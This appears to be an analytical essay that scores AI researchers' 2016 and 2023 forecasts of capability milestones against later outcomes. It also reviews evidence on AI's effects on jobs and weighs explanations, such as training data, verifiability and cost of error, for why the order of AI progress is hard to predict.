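| Milestone | Median wait, in years | Expected around | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a clothes-shop worker | 5.6 | 2022 | Not yet |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Handle telephone banking | 8.2 | 2024 | Not clearly |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | 2026 | 2022 |
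| Compose a Top 40 song | 11.4 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Beat the best human runners over 5 km | 11.8 | 2028 | April 2026 |
| Write a best-seller | 33 | 2049 | No confirmed case |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 | 2050 | Late 2025 |
| Produce publishable mathematics | 43.4 | 2059 | Only partly |

The researchers put a physical task first, but they did not hold the popular view. They expected AI to produce a hit song 32 years before publishable mathematics, and they expected it to write a school essay before a robot could run fast. They thought writing a best-seller and doing well in a mathematics competition were about equally far off.

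The researchers also thought their own job would be among the hardest to automate. Asked about four whole occupations, they expected truck drivers and shop assistants to be automated first, then surgeons, and AI researchers last. Respondents who had studied in different regions largely agreed on this order but disagreed about the dates. Those who had studied in Asia expected surgeons to be automated in about 31 years and those who had studied in Europe expected it in 46, but respondents from every region expected AI researchers to take at least 80.

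That agreement is not very reassuring, because OpenAI's agents can already do nearly half of the shorter research tasks they are given, while surgeons still mostly control surgical robots by hand.

### Counting the pairs

A simple way to score a predicted order is to compare the milestones two at a time. A pair is right if the milestone the researchers expected first did arrive first. We can score a pair once either milestone has arrived, because we then know which came first.

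Ten milestones make 45 pairs. Six milestones have not clearly arrived in full, and they form 15 pairs among themselves. Python and telephone banking also drop out as a pair because they had the same predicted wait:

45 − 15 − 1 = 29 pairs

The researchers were right about 15 of these and wrong about 14, which is about as good as tossing a coin.

The researchers made the most errors on the Putnam competition, which they misordered in six of its nine pairs. They expected it after nearly everything else, and it arrived third. They misordered the running robot in five of its nine pairs, mostly because it arrived before easier-sounding tasks such as folding laundry. They misordered laundry in all four of its pairs. Excluding pairs that involve the Putnam or laundry, they ordered 12 of 17 correctly.

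The score depends on a few debatable decisions. It counts mathematical research as unfinished, because it is not clear that AI chooses what to prove. If proofs alone count as mathematical research, there are 34 pairs and the researchers were right about only 15. The score also dates the Python and essay tasks from their first demonstrations, since the two became reliable at nearly the same time. It counts the researchers' prediction that the Python task would come before the LEGO task as correct, although the predicted waits differed by only 0.2 years.

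The result is also provisional. The researchers' final score could be anywhere from 34%, if all 15 missing pairs turn out wrong, to 68% (30 out of 44), if they all turn out right. A robot that learned to fold laundry next month would improve the score, even though it would arrive almost five years later than they predicted.

The same method can test cruder rules on the thirteen pairs that contain one mental and one physical task. The researchers ordered five of these pairs correctly. A rule that all mental tasks come first gives the right order for nine, and the popular rule that physical tasks come first does so for four. All four of the mental-first rule's errors involve the running robot, which arrived before telephone banking, the hit song, the best-seller and full mathematical research.

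Moravec's paradox therefore fits this list of tasks better than the experts' forecasts do, although Moravec never claimed that all mental work would come first. The list has only three physical tasks, so a different choice of tasks could easily change the result.

### Levermore's score in 2023

Levermore scored all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that machines had met ten of them. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine, which was close to the actual total. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a laboratory could meet it within a year, so he used the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey, not six and a half.

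He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

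The researchers scored 0.19, where lower is better. A revision two days later changed the verdicts on two milestones, playing the video game StarCraft II and explaining moves in games, which raised the score to 0.21. The researchers would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

Levermore's most useful comparison was with shuffled forecasts, in which laundry, for example, might get the dates predicted for poker. The score rose to 0.31. Shuffling only changes which task each date belongs to, so the difference suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come sooner.

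But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the result was unusually bad. For scoring, he had rounded the researchers' probabilities to 10% for 24 milestones, 50% for seven and 90% for one. In a random shuffle, each forecast has a 10 in 32 chance of landing on a milestone that happened. The average score for each group is then:

- **10% forecasts:** (10/32 × 0.81) + (22/32 × 0.01) = 0.26
- **50% forecasts:** 0.25
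- **90% forecast:** (10/32 × 0.01) + (22/32 × 0.81) = 0.56

The average over all possible shuffles is therefore

(24 × 0.26 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.56) / 32 = 0.27

The real score of 0.21 is still better than that. Of the eight milestones that the researchers thought at least as likely as not, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24. This suggests a little skill at ordering, but with so few milestones it could be luck. Someone who gave every milestone the same 9 in 32 chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts.

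The bigger limitation is that the scoring stopped so early. In February 2023, AI had not yet reached the Putnam or mathematical research milestones, so the researchers got full credit for expecting them much later. A forecast of 2050 would have received full credit at that point even if AI went on to reach the milestone in 2025.

By the end of February 2023, AI had achieved only the Python and essay tasks, and the researchers had predicted the order correctly for 12 of 16 pairs of tasks. The Putnam and running-robot tasks later added 13 pairs, and the researchers were right about only three of them.

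Levermore noticed that AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and programming and behind them in games and robotics, but he was unsure whether this would continue. Robots are still behind the forecasts at handling objects, although running robots have since moved ahead of theirs.

### How the forecasts moved

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran another survey of researchers and contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. Their predicted date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2062 to 2076. Too few people answered both surveys for the change to mean much, but there was no sign that they anticipated language models.

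The next two surveys took place in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each task. The predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

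Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original milestones and later for the other 11, and the average shift was one year. Some of these dates moved more between 2016 and 2023.

| Task | Date in the 2016 survey | Date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2022 | Between 2023 and 2033 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 |
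| Install the wiring in a new home | Not asked | 2040 |
| Write a best-seller | 2049 | By 2033 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | By 2033 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 |

The researchers had moved their forecasts for the Putnam and the best-seller at least 16 years earlier, and their forecast for laundry later. These changes were in the right direction, but far too small for mathematics. The last row covers long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Researchers expected this task to take 27 years, the longest of all 39 tasks in the 2023 survey. Two of the Millennium problems were solved about three years after the survey. An OpenAI model had resolved Navier–Stokes by late September 2026, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann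 hypothesis that November.

AI researchers also expected robots to be able to wire a house five years before AI could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a Millennium Prize problem. Wiring a house involves drilling through joists and pulling cable through walls that are often not exactly where the plans show them. No robot appears close to doing the whole job.

The 2023 survey also asked some researchers to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues grouped the answers by broad occupation. Computing and mathematics was the most common group with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. The group that includes arts, entertainment and sport came fifth with 39. So even after a year of ChatGPT, many AI researchers expected work like their own to be automated later than creative work.

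### Forecasts from other groups

Machine-learning researchers know the technology but are not trained forecasters. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined predictions from Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy. The tournament offered prize money and asked 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023.

The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall they did only slightly better than chance. The machine-learning researchers also underestimated progress on the Putnam and the Millennium problems, which, like benchmarks, have a clear test of success. But the tournament had no questions about when machines would do different kinds of work, and Prieto doubted that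 some of its measures, such as a ranking of supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, had much to do with AI.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public on AI's effect on the American economy. That effect depends on how widely people use AI as well as on which tasks it can do.

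Forecasts also vary with the forecaster's own life. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked experts how far machines could take over housework and care. Male experts in Japan were notably pessimistic, which the researchers connected to the unequal division of housework between Japanese men and women. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, about 92% of respondents were men and only 5% were women, so we can't tell from it whether a more balanced group would have been less optimistic about automating laundry.

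## Whether jobs have followed the same order

Job losses have followed the popular forecast more closely than capabilities have. Machines displaced factory workers first and clerks later. Since 2022 some freelance writers and illustrators have lost work to AI, and it may be keeping young people out of office jobs. Experienced programmers and analysts have not yet lost jobs on a comparable scale.

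### Factory work went first

Power looms reduced the number of handloom weavers in Britain's cotton industry from about 240,000 around 1820 to fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s. Office machines did not displace clerks on that scale until well into the twentieth century.

In the United States, manufacturing employment peaked at about 19.5 million in 1979, fell to about 11.5 million by 2010 and has recovered only slightly. Machines caused only part of the decline. Companies also moved production abroad, and competition from cheap Chinese imports closed many factories. Economists disagree about how much robots contributed. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared 17 countries and found no significant fall in total employment.

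Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that the jobs most exposed to robots have lost more pay and employment than others over the past 50 years. Many of those jobs also faced foreign competition, so this doesn't show how much of the loss robots caused. But routine physical work was the first kind that machines displaced at scale.

### How an exposure measure is built

Job losses are hard to attribute to a particular technology. Economists therefore estimate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work a technology could do or speed up, and then check whether the more exposed occupations fared worse.

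The most widely used ratings of jobs' exposure to language models come from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET and scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

Anthropic added a second score based on records of how people use its Claude models at work. A task gets full weight if Claude does it with little human involvement, half weight if Claude helps a person do it, and no weight if Claude rarely does it.

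A medical assistant's job shows how the scores combine. Authorising drug refills scored 1 in the 2023 ratings, and Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Share of working time | Could a language model speed it up? | Does Claude do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising drug refills | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Keeping medical records | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
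| Booking appointments | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Taking blood and preparing rooms | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each score by its share of working time and adding the results gives two totals:

theoretical exposure = 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45

observed exposure = 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.35

Neither number is the assistant's chance of losing the job. A clinic could use the time saved to see more patients.

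### Exposure and pay

In 2013 Frey and Osborne found that the risk of automation fell as pay and education rose. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with better-paid jobs more exposed.

This apparently complete reversal mostly reflects which technology the researchers were measuring. Webb, an economist then at Stanford, had already separated three technologies in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019) by comparing job descriptions with patents. Webb took verb-noun pairs from each occupation's tasks and looked for the same pairs in patent titles. For example, a doctor's task of diagnosing a condition would match a patent for a method of diagnosing diseases.

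| Measure | Technology | Most exposed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers and robots together | Low-paid |
| Webb, 2019 | Robots | Low-paid |
| Webb, 2019 | Software | Middle-paid |
| Webb, 2019 | AI | High-paid |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Language models | Higher-paid |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Robots | Lower-paid |

Webb deserves more credit than he usually gets, because he published the AI result three years before ChatGPT. He was less accurate about particular jobs. He ranked clinical laboratory technicians and optometrists near the top of his list, but chatbots have changed those jobs far less than they have changed programming. Brookings, a Washington research institute, used his measure to produce a list that has proved more accurate, including programmers, market research specialists and financial managers.

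Evidence from patents can also differ from the economists' old rule about routine work. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) criticised Webb's reliance on matching pairs of words, but its own patent-based measure likewise suggested that AI affects non-routine tasks as well as routine ones.

The pay gap between workers who are more and less exposed to AI is large when researchers measure exposure from records of actual AI use. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in its records. Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the exposed group earned 47% more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

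### What people use AI for

These usage records match the later exposure measures fairly well. Eloundou and colleagues had rated about 97% of the tasks that Anthropic observed as at least partly feasible. In the latest Economic Index, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), computing and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of Claude's use but 4% of American jobs. Construction, transport and food preparation were all under-represented.

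But people use AI for far less than it could do. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings implied that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematics, whereas Anthropic found that Claude covered 33%. Coverage was much higher in some jobs, reaching 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data-entry clerks. Those two figures are close even though programming was supposed to be safe from automation and data entry was a standard example of routine work.

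Management fits the earlier measures poorly. It accounts for 7% of American jobs but only 4% of Claude sessions. Yet managers were heavily over-represented among the users who answered Anthropic's survey, so they seem to use Claude mostly for things other than managing.

Creative writing is also unusual because more than 80% of the conversations that produced it were personal and only 13% were for work. Much of it was fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds, and most of these users would probably never have paid an author. AI can therefore do a lot of creative work without replacing anyone who does it for a living.

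All these figures come from one company whose products are especially popular with programmers. They also leave out people who make illustrations with Midjourney or songs with Suno.

### Freelance writers and illustrators

Freelancers are a good group in which to look for early effects, because a customer can stop hiring them overnight without making anybody redundant.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on a large online platform. They compared people in occupations that a new AI tool affected with people in other occupations, before and after the tool's release. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in writing-related work got about 2% fewer jobs a month, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. Image generators had larger effects. Freelancers who did design and illustration got about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less. More skilled freelancers were not clearly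 protected, and the best may even have lost more than the others.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found bigger effects on demand in about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Their comparison group was work that language models could not easily do, such as video and audio services. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing fell by about 30% relative to that group, and posts for software and web development fell by about 21%. Posts for image creation fell by about 17% after image generators came out.

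These studies are the clearest evidence that AI took paid work from creative people early. But online freelancing is a small market, and the jobs are often short and simple. A company that stops paying freelancers to write product descriptions may still keep its staff writers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on regular employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and the researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

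They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

The picture was much worse for people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110:

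89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of jobs grew by about 10%.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people for these jobs, not because more of those already employed left or were dismissed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

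Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the knowledge people get from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and bad at what people learn on the job. If so, the old distinction between what people can and can't write down still affects who gets hired, even though it no longer limits what machines can do.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and there are three good reasons for caution:

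- **Education:** Exposed jobs employ many more graduates. When the researchers allowed for this, the shortfall in the most exposed group, compared with the least exposed, halved from 18 percentage points to 9.
- **The pandemic:** Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom.
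- **The sample:** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, where it could have been chance.

The education result is hard to interpret because, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes some of AI's real effect from the estimate. The gap kept widening for more than three years after the pandemic boom had unwound, so the second explanation looks incomplete.

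Evidence from other studies is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this weakening in the payroll data. However, they found that hiring rates had fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure, and a general slowdown in hiring may hurt young people most.

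Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI. It estimated that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this was barely statistically significant. Such a fall might not raise unemployment, because a young person who stays at university or takes a job in a café instead would not count as unemployed.

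Pay may have changed too, but researchers disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was largest among the lowest earners, although exposure to language models is generally higher in well-paid jobs.

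Employers' own explanations don't settle whether AI caused their layoffs. Altman said in March 2026 that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI "whether or not it really is about AI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*).

### Why employment lags behind capability

Altman had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by 2026 than it did, and told a conference in May that he was "delighted to be wrong", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* (2026).

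For physical work, the main obstacle is cost. Anthropic estimated that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. The first figure is generous because it includes tasks that a robot can do only in a place designed for it, such as an assembly line. Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. If that continues, in about 40 years robots will cost about 70% less and be cheaper than people for 10% of tasks. Better AI could shorten the wait by letting cheaper robots do more, but even after a sudden advance in robotics, employers would still have to buy expensive machines.

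Laws can keep people in a job however good the machine is. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. Employers are also liable for a machine's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about a discount for bereaved travellers.

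Somebody therefore has to check important work, which takes time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement.

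Customers and colleagues may also want to deal with a person. Altman once had AI answer all his Slack messages and emails, but went back to answering some himself because he cared about those relationships.

Most jobs also combine several tasks, and automating one of them rarely removes the need for a worker. In 최's example, a robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating all of these tasks would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

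A forecast can go badly wrong when it treats a job as a single task, as one did for radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would read scans better than they did. Software did become very good at finding many specific abnormalities, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology.

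Even when AI does most of a job, employment can rise if customers want much more of the product at a lower price. If programmers become twice as productive and the price of software halves, a company that orders three times as much software will need 50% more programmers. If it orders only 50% more software, it will need 25% fewer. Exposure scores don't measure this demand, so employment can grow in one occupation and shrink in another that is equally exposed.

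## Why the order is hard to forecast

In 2016, researchers who build AI systems predicted the order of ten milestones about as well as random guessing would have. People have offered at least six explanations of why the order is hard to foresee. Each explains part of the history, but each is wrong about, or doesn't cover, at least one well-known case.

### Human effort is a poor guide

Most people judge how difficult a task is by how difficult they find it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises one of them as the assumption that whatever feels hard to people is hard in itself, which would make chess harder for a machine than common sense.

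Knowing about the fallacy doesn't make the right order obvious. The year before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell listed conversational companions alongside housekeeping robots as things that had turned out much harder to build than expected.

Erdil looked for a better guide than human effort. His revision of Moravec's evolutionary argument starts from how little information a child inherits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At two bits a letter, that is 750 megabytes (Erdil says 400), less than a hundred-thousandth as much. So evolution can't have stored the brain's learned connections in the genome. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that each person has to learn the rest.

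He then estimates how much computation that learning takes. Each connection fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one multiplication and addition in an artificial network:

10^14 connections × 1 to 100 firings a second = 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second

A person lives for about 10^9 seconds before the age of 30, so the total is

10^14 to 10^16 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 operations

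AI developers have already used more computation than this. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Such models are also trained on far more text than any person could read. If they learned as well as the brain does, they would already be better than people at everything.

Erdil infers that the brain has better methods for some skills. These should be the skills that were under strong selection pressure for a long time, such as seeing and grasping. Basic communication is old too, but an animal gains little from communicating well with others that can't, so there was little pressure to improve it. Unlike Moravec's own version, this explains why chatbots came before household robots.

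Erdil treats large variation between people as a clue that evolution has not refined an ability. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil takes the gap between mathematicians as a sign that machines will learn mathematics early, whereas other people conclude from it that mathematics is hard.

A small genome may not mean that the brain learns almost everything. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out that animals are born with many abilities, so the genome must contain compact rules for wiring the brain. They compressed artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and found that, before any training, the compressed networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. This barely weakens Erdil's conclusion, because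 if a foal inherits much of what it needs to walk, evolution has refined walking even more than he assumed.

Surgery is a bigger problem for the clue about variation. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues had surgeons rate videos of 20 other surgeons operating. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter had complications almost three times as often as patients of the highest-rated quarter. By that clue, such a wide gap suggests that surgery should be automated early, but Erdil put it late because it needs dexterity. That was sensible, but it relied on the old observation about hands and eyes, not on the clue. Running is a clearer failure, because it is an ancient skill and robots became faster at it than the best human runners before any robot was known to assemble whatever LEGO set it was given.

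### Training data

Language models and image generators learned from text and pictures that people had put online for other reasons. Robots had little comparable data to learn from, because hardly anyone had recorded how their fingers moved during tasks such as folding a shirt.

The roboticist Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, put a number on the difference. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at everything used to train a large model, while the largest collection of robot movements then reported amounted to about one year. The first figure is easy to check. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, without stopping to sleep, reading them would take

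11 trillion ÷ 250 ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year = about 84,000 years

Goldberg describes four ways to get more robot data, all with drawbacks:

- **Remote control:** This is slow and takes skill.
- **Simulation:** This works well for robots that walk or fly. It is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
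- **Online video:** YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from a flat picture.
- **Working robots:** Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. The parcels vary, but the task and the surroundings hardly do.

He joked that at the current rate of collection a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. That figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the largest collection doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years of data in 17 years, and nobody knows whether robots need that much.

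Epoch AI's figures support the view that data was the main constraint on robotics in 2025. The largest models for handling objects were trained with about 1% as much computation as the leading models in other fields, even counting the training of any language model they were built on. Robot builders could have bought more computing power, but they lacked enough data to make use of it. This is evidence against Moravec's idea that slow computers were the main obstacle for robots, at least by 2025.

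If the availability of training data decides the order, then writing, pictures and programming should come early and manual work late. That is mostly what happened. But mathematicians have published far less than novelists, and there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to train on, yet Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, before any confirmed machine-written best-seller. A machine can produce its own training data if there is a way to check which attempts were good. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in 2017 without studying any human games, by playing against itself and learning from the results.

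### Checkable answers

In 2025, the AI researcher Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a result is to check, the easier it is to train AI to produce it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Wei's ideal task meets five conditions: people agree on what a good answer is, a computer can check an answer within seconds, it can check many answers at once, its scores closely match the answers' real quality, and those scores rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Some tasks can be made to meet these conditions, for instance if somebody writes an answer key or a set of tests beforehand.

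In *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Karpathy compared this with the older rule about routine work. He wrote that the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job in the 1980s was to ask whether somebody could specify it, whereas the best question now is whether somebody can verify it. A system must also be able to practise by starting again after each attempt, making many attempts and getting an automatic score for each.

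Robots have the most trouble getting enough practice. Anyone can see whether a towel is folded, but if each attempt takes two minutes, one robot needs almost four years of continuous work to make a million attempts, and somebody has to crumple the towel after each one. By contrast, if a program's tests take one second, 1,000 processors can run them a million times in 17 minutes.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, turned this reasoning into a forecast for 894 occupations. They had an AI model score nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily someone could verify the result or simulate the setting. If S is a task's average score, then

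index = (S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task that averages 7 therefore gets 67. An occupation's index is the average for its tasks, with important tasks counting for more.

| Occupation or group | Index |
|---|---|
| Data-entry keyers | 76 |
| Payroll clerks | 75 |
| Computing and mathematics | 56 |
| Office and administrative support | 53 |
| Construction | 8 |
| Dishwashers | 0 |

The top of the list looks a lot like the first wave that Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013, with clerks in front. The bottom is less informative, because the researchers gave a zero to the 44% of tasks that need a body. They were measuring what AI can learn in software, so the index can't show that AI will reach construction late. Two other AI models produced almost the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97, but three models trained on similar text may share errors.

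Image generation doesn't fit the explanation that AI improves sooner at tasks whose results can be checked. Karpathy expected creative tasks to lag, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate musicians low, partly because people judge music subjectively. Yet image generators were in everyday use by 2022, years before AI proved major theorems. A diffusion model's training is checkable in one sense, since the developers know exactly what noise they added to each picture. But by that standard every task with enough recorded examples is checkable, and this explanation becomes the same as the one about data.

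Being easy to check isn't enough to make a task solvable either. A computer can quickly confirm that two 300-digit primes are the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but there is no publicly known way to find them in a reasonable time. Wei could answer that factoring fails his last condition, because a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. His law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so people can defend it by saying that any task AI fails at was impossible.

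### The cost of error

A bad picture goes in the bin, but a bad turn can kill somebody. A machine is worth using if its successes are worth more than its failures cost, which sets a limit on how often it can fail:

highest tolerable failure rate = value of a success ÷ (value of a success + cost of a failure)

Suppose a good picture is worth $20 and a bad one wastes 10 cents. An image generator is then worth using even if it fails 199 times out of 200. If a taxi ride is also worth $20 and a fatal crash costs $10 million, a self-driving taxi is worth using only if it has fewer than about one fatal crash in 500,000 rides. These dollar figures are invented, and the real standard for taxis is much stricter because human drivers already do better. They have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or roughly one per 20 million five-mile rides.

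Damaging errors delay everyday use. They also slow learning, because a self-driving car can't learn from a million crashes the way a chess program can learn from a million lost games.

This explanation puts writing and pictures first, then physical work where mistakes do little harm, and driving and surgery last. It therefore wrongly predicts that laundry folding would come long before driving. Dropping a towel does no harm, and Goldberg notes that parcel-sorting robots stay in service even though they drop a package a few times an hour. Yet Waymo was already selling driverless rides in 2020.

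One good reason, given by Rivière and Denain (2026) in *Where Autonomy Works*, is that handling objects is harder for robots than moving around. A 10-centimetre error doesn't matter when a robot is crossing a room, but it would make the robot miss a glass it was reaching for. A robot that is only travelling also doesn't have to control how hard it presses on things, and what it learns in simulation carries over better to the real world. In February 2026 they rated underwater inspection as in commercial production, but basic laundry as only "validated in lab". Connecting the cables inside a computer case was further behind, and assembling furniture was still at an early research stage.

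"Cost of error" can mean how much harm a failure does or how small a mistake is enough to cause one. Failures in driving do more harm than failures in folding laundry, but smaller errors of position can make folding fail. A forecaster who considers only the harm will wrongly expect folding to be automated before driving.

### Different routes to the same result

Forecasters have often assumed that a task requiring general intelligence in people would also require it in machines. Hofstadter thought in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. Davis notes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could only produce extraordinarily good moves. It couldn't explain what checkmate was or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

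Economists made a similar mistake about driving. Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, two of the three economists behind the routine-task model, who in 2004 found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce what a driver does when turning left across oncoming traffic. Google's car later steered without anyone having found those rules, by matching what its sensors detected against a very detailed map. Their co-author David Autor compared it to a train on invisible tracks for this reason. Susskind calls the economists "old-fashioned purists" for assuming that a machine would need the driver's rules.

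Given the history of such mistakes, a forecaster who hears that a task must wait for machines with general intelligence, emotions or a body should ask whether there might be a shortcut. But the explanation doesn't imply any particular order, because it doesn't identify which tasks have shortcuts. Inventors tried to find one for laundry by building special folding machines, without much success.

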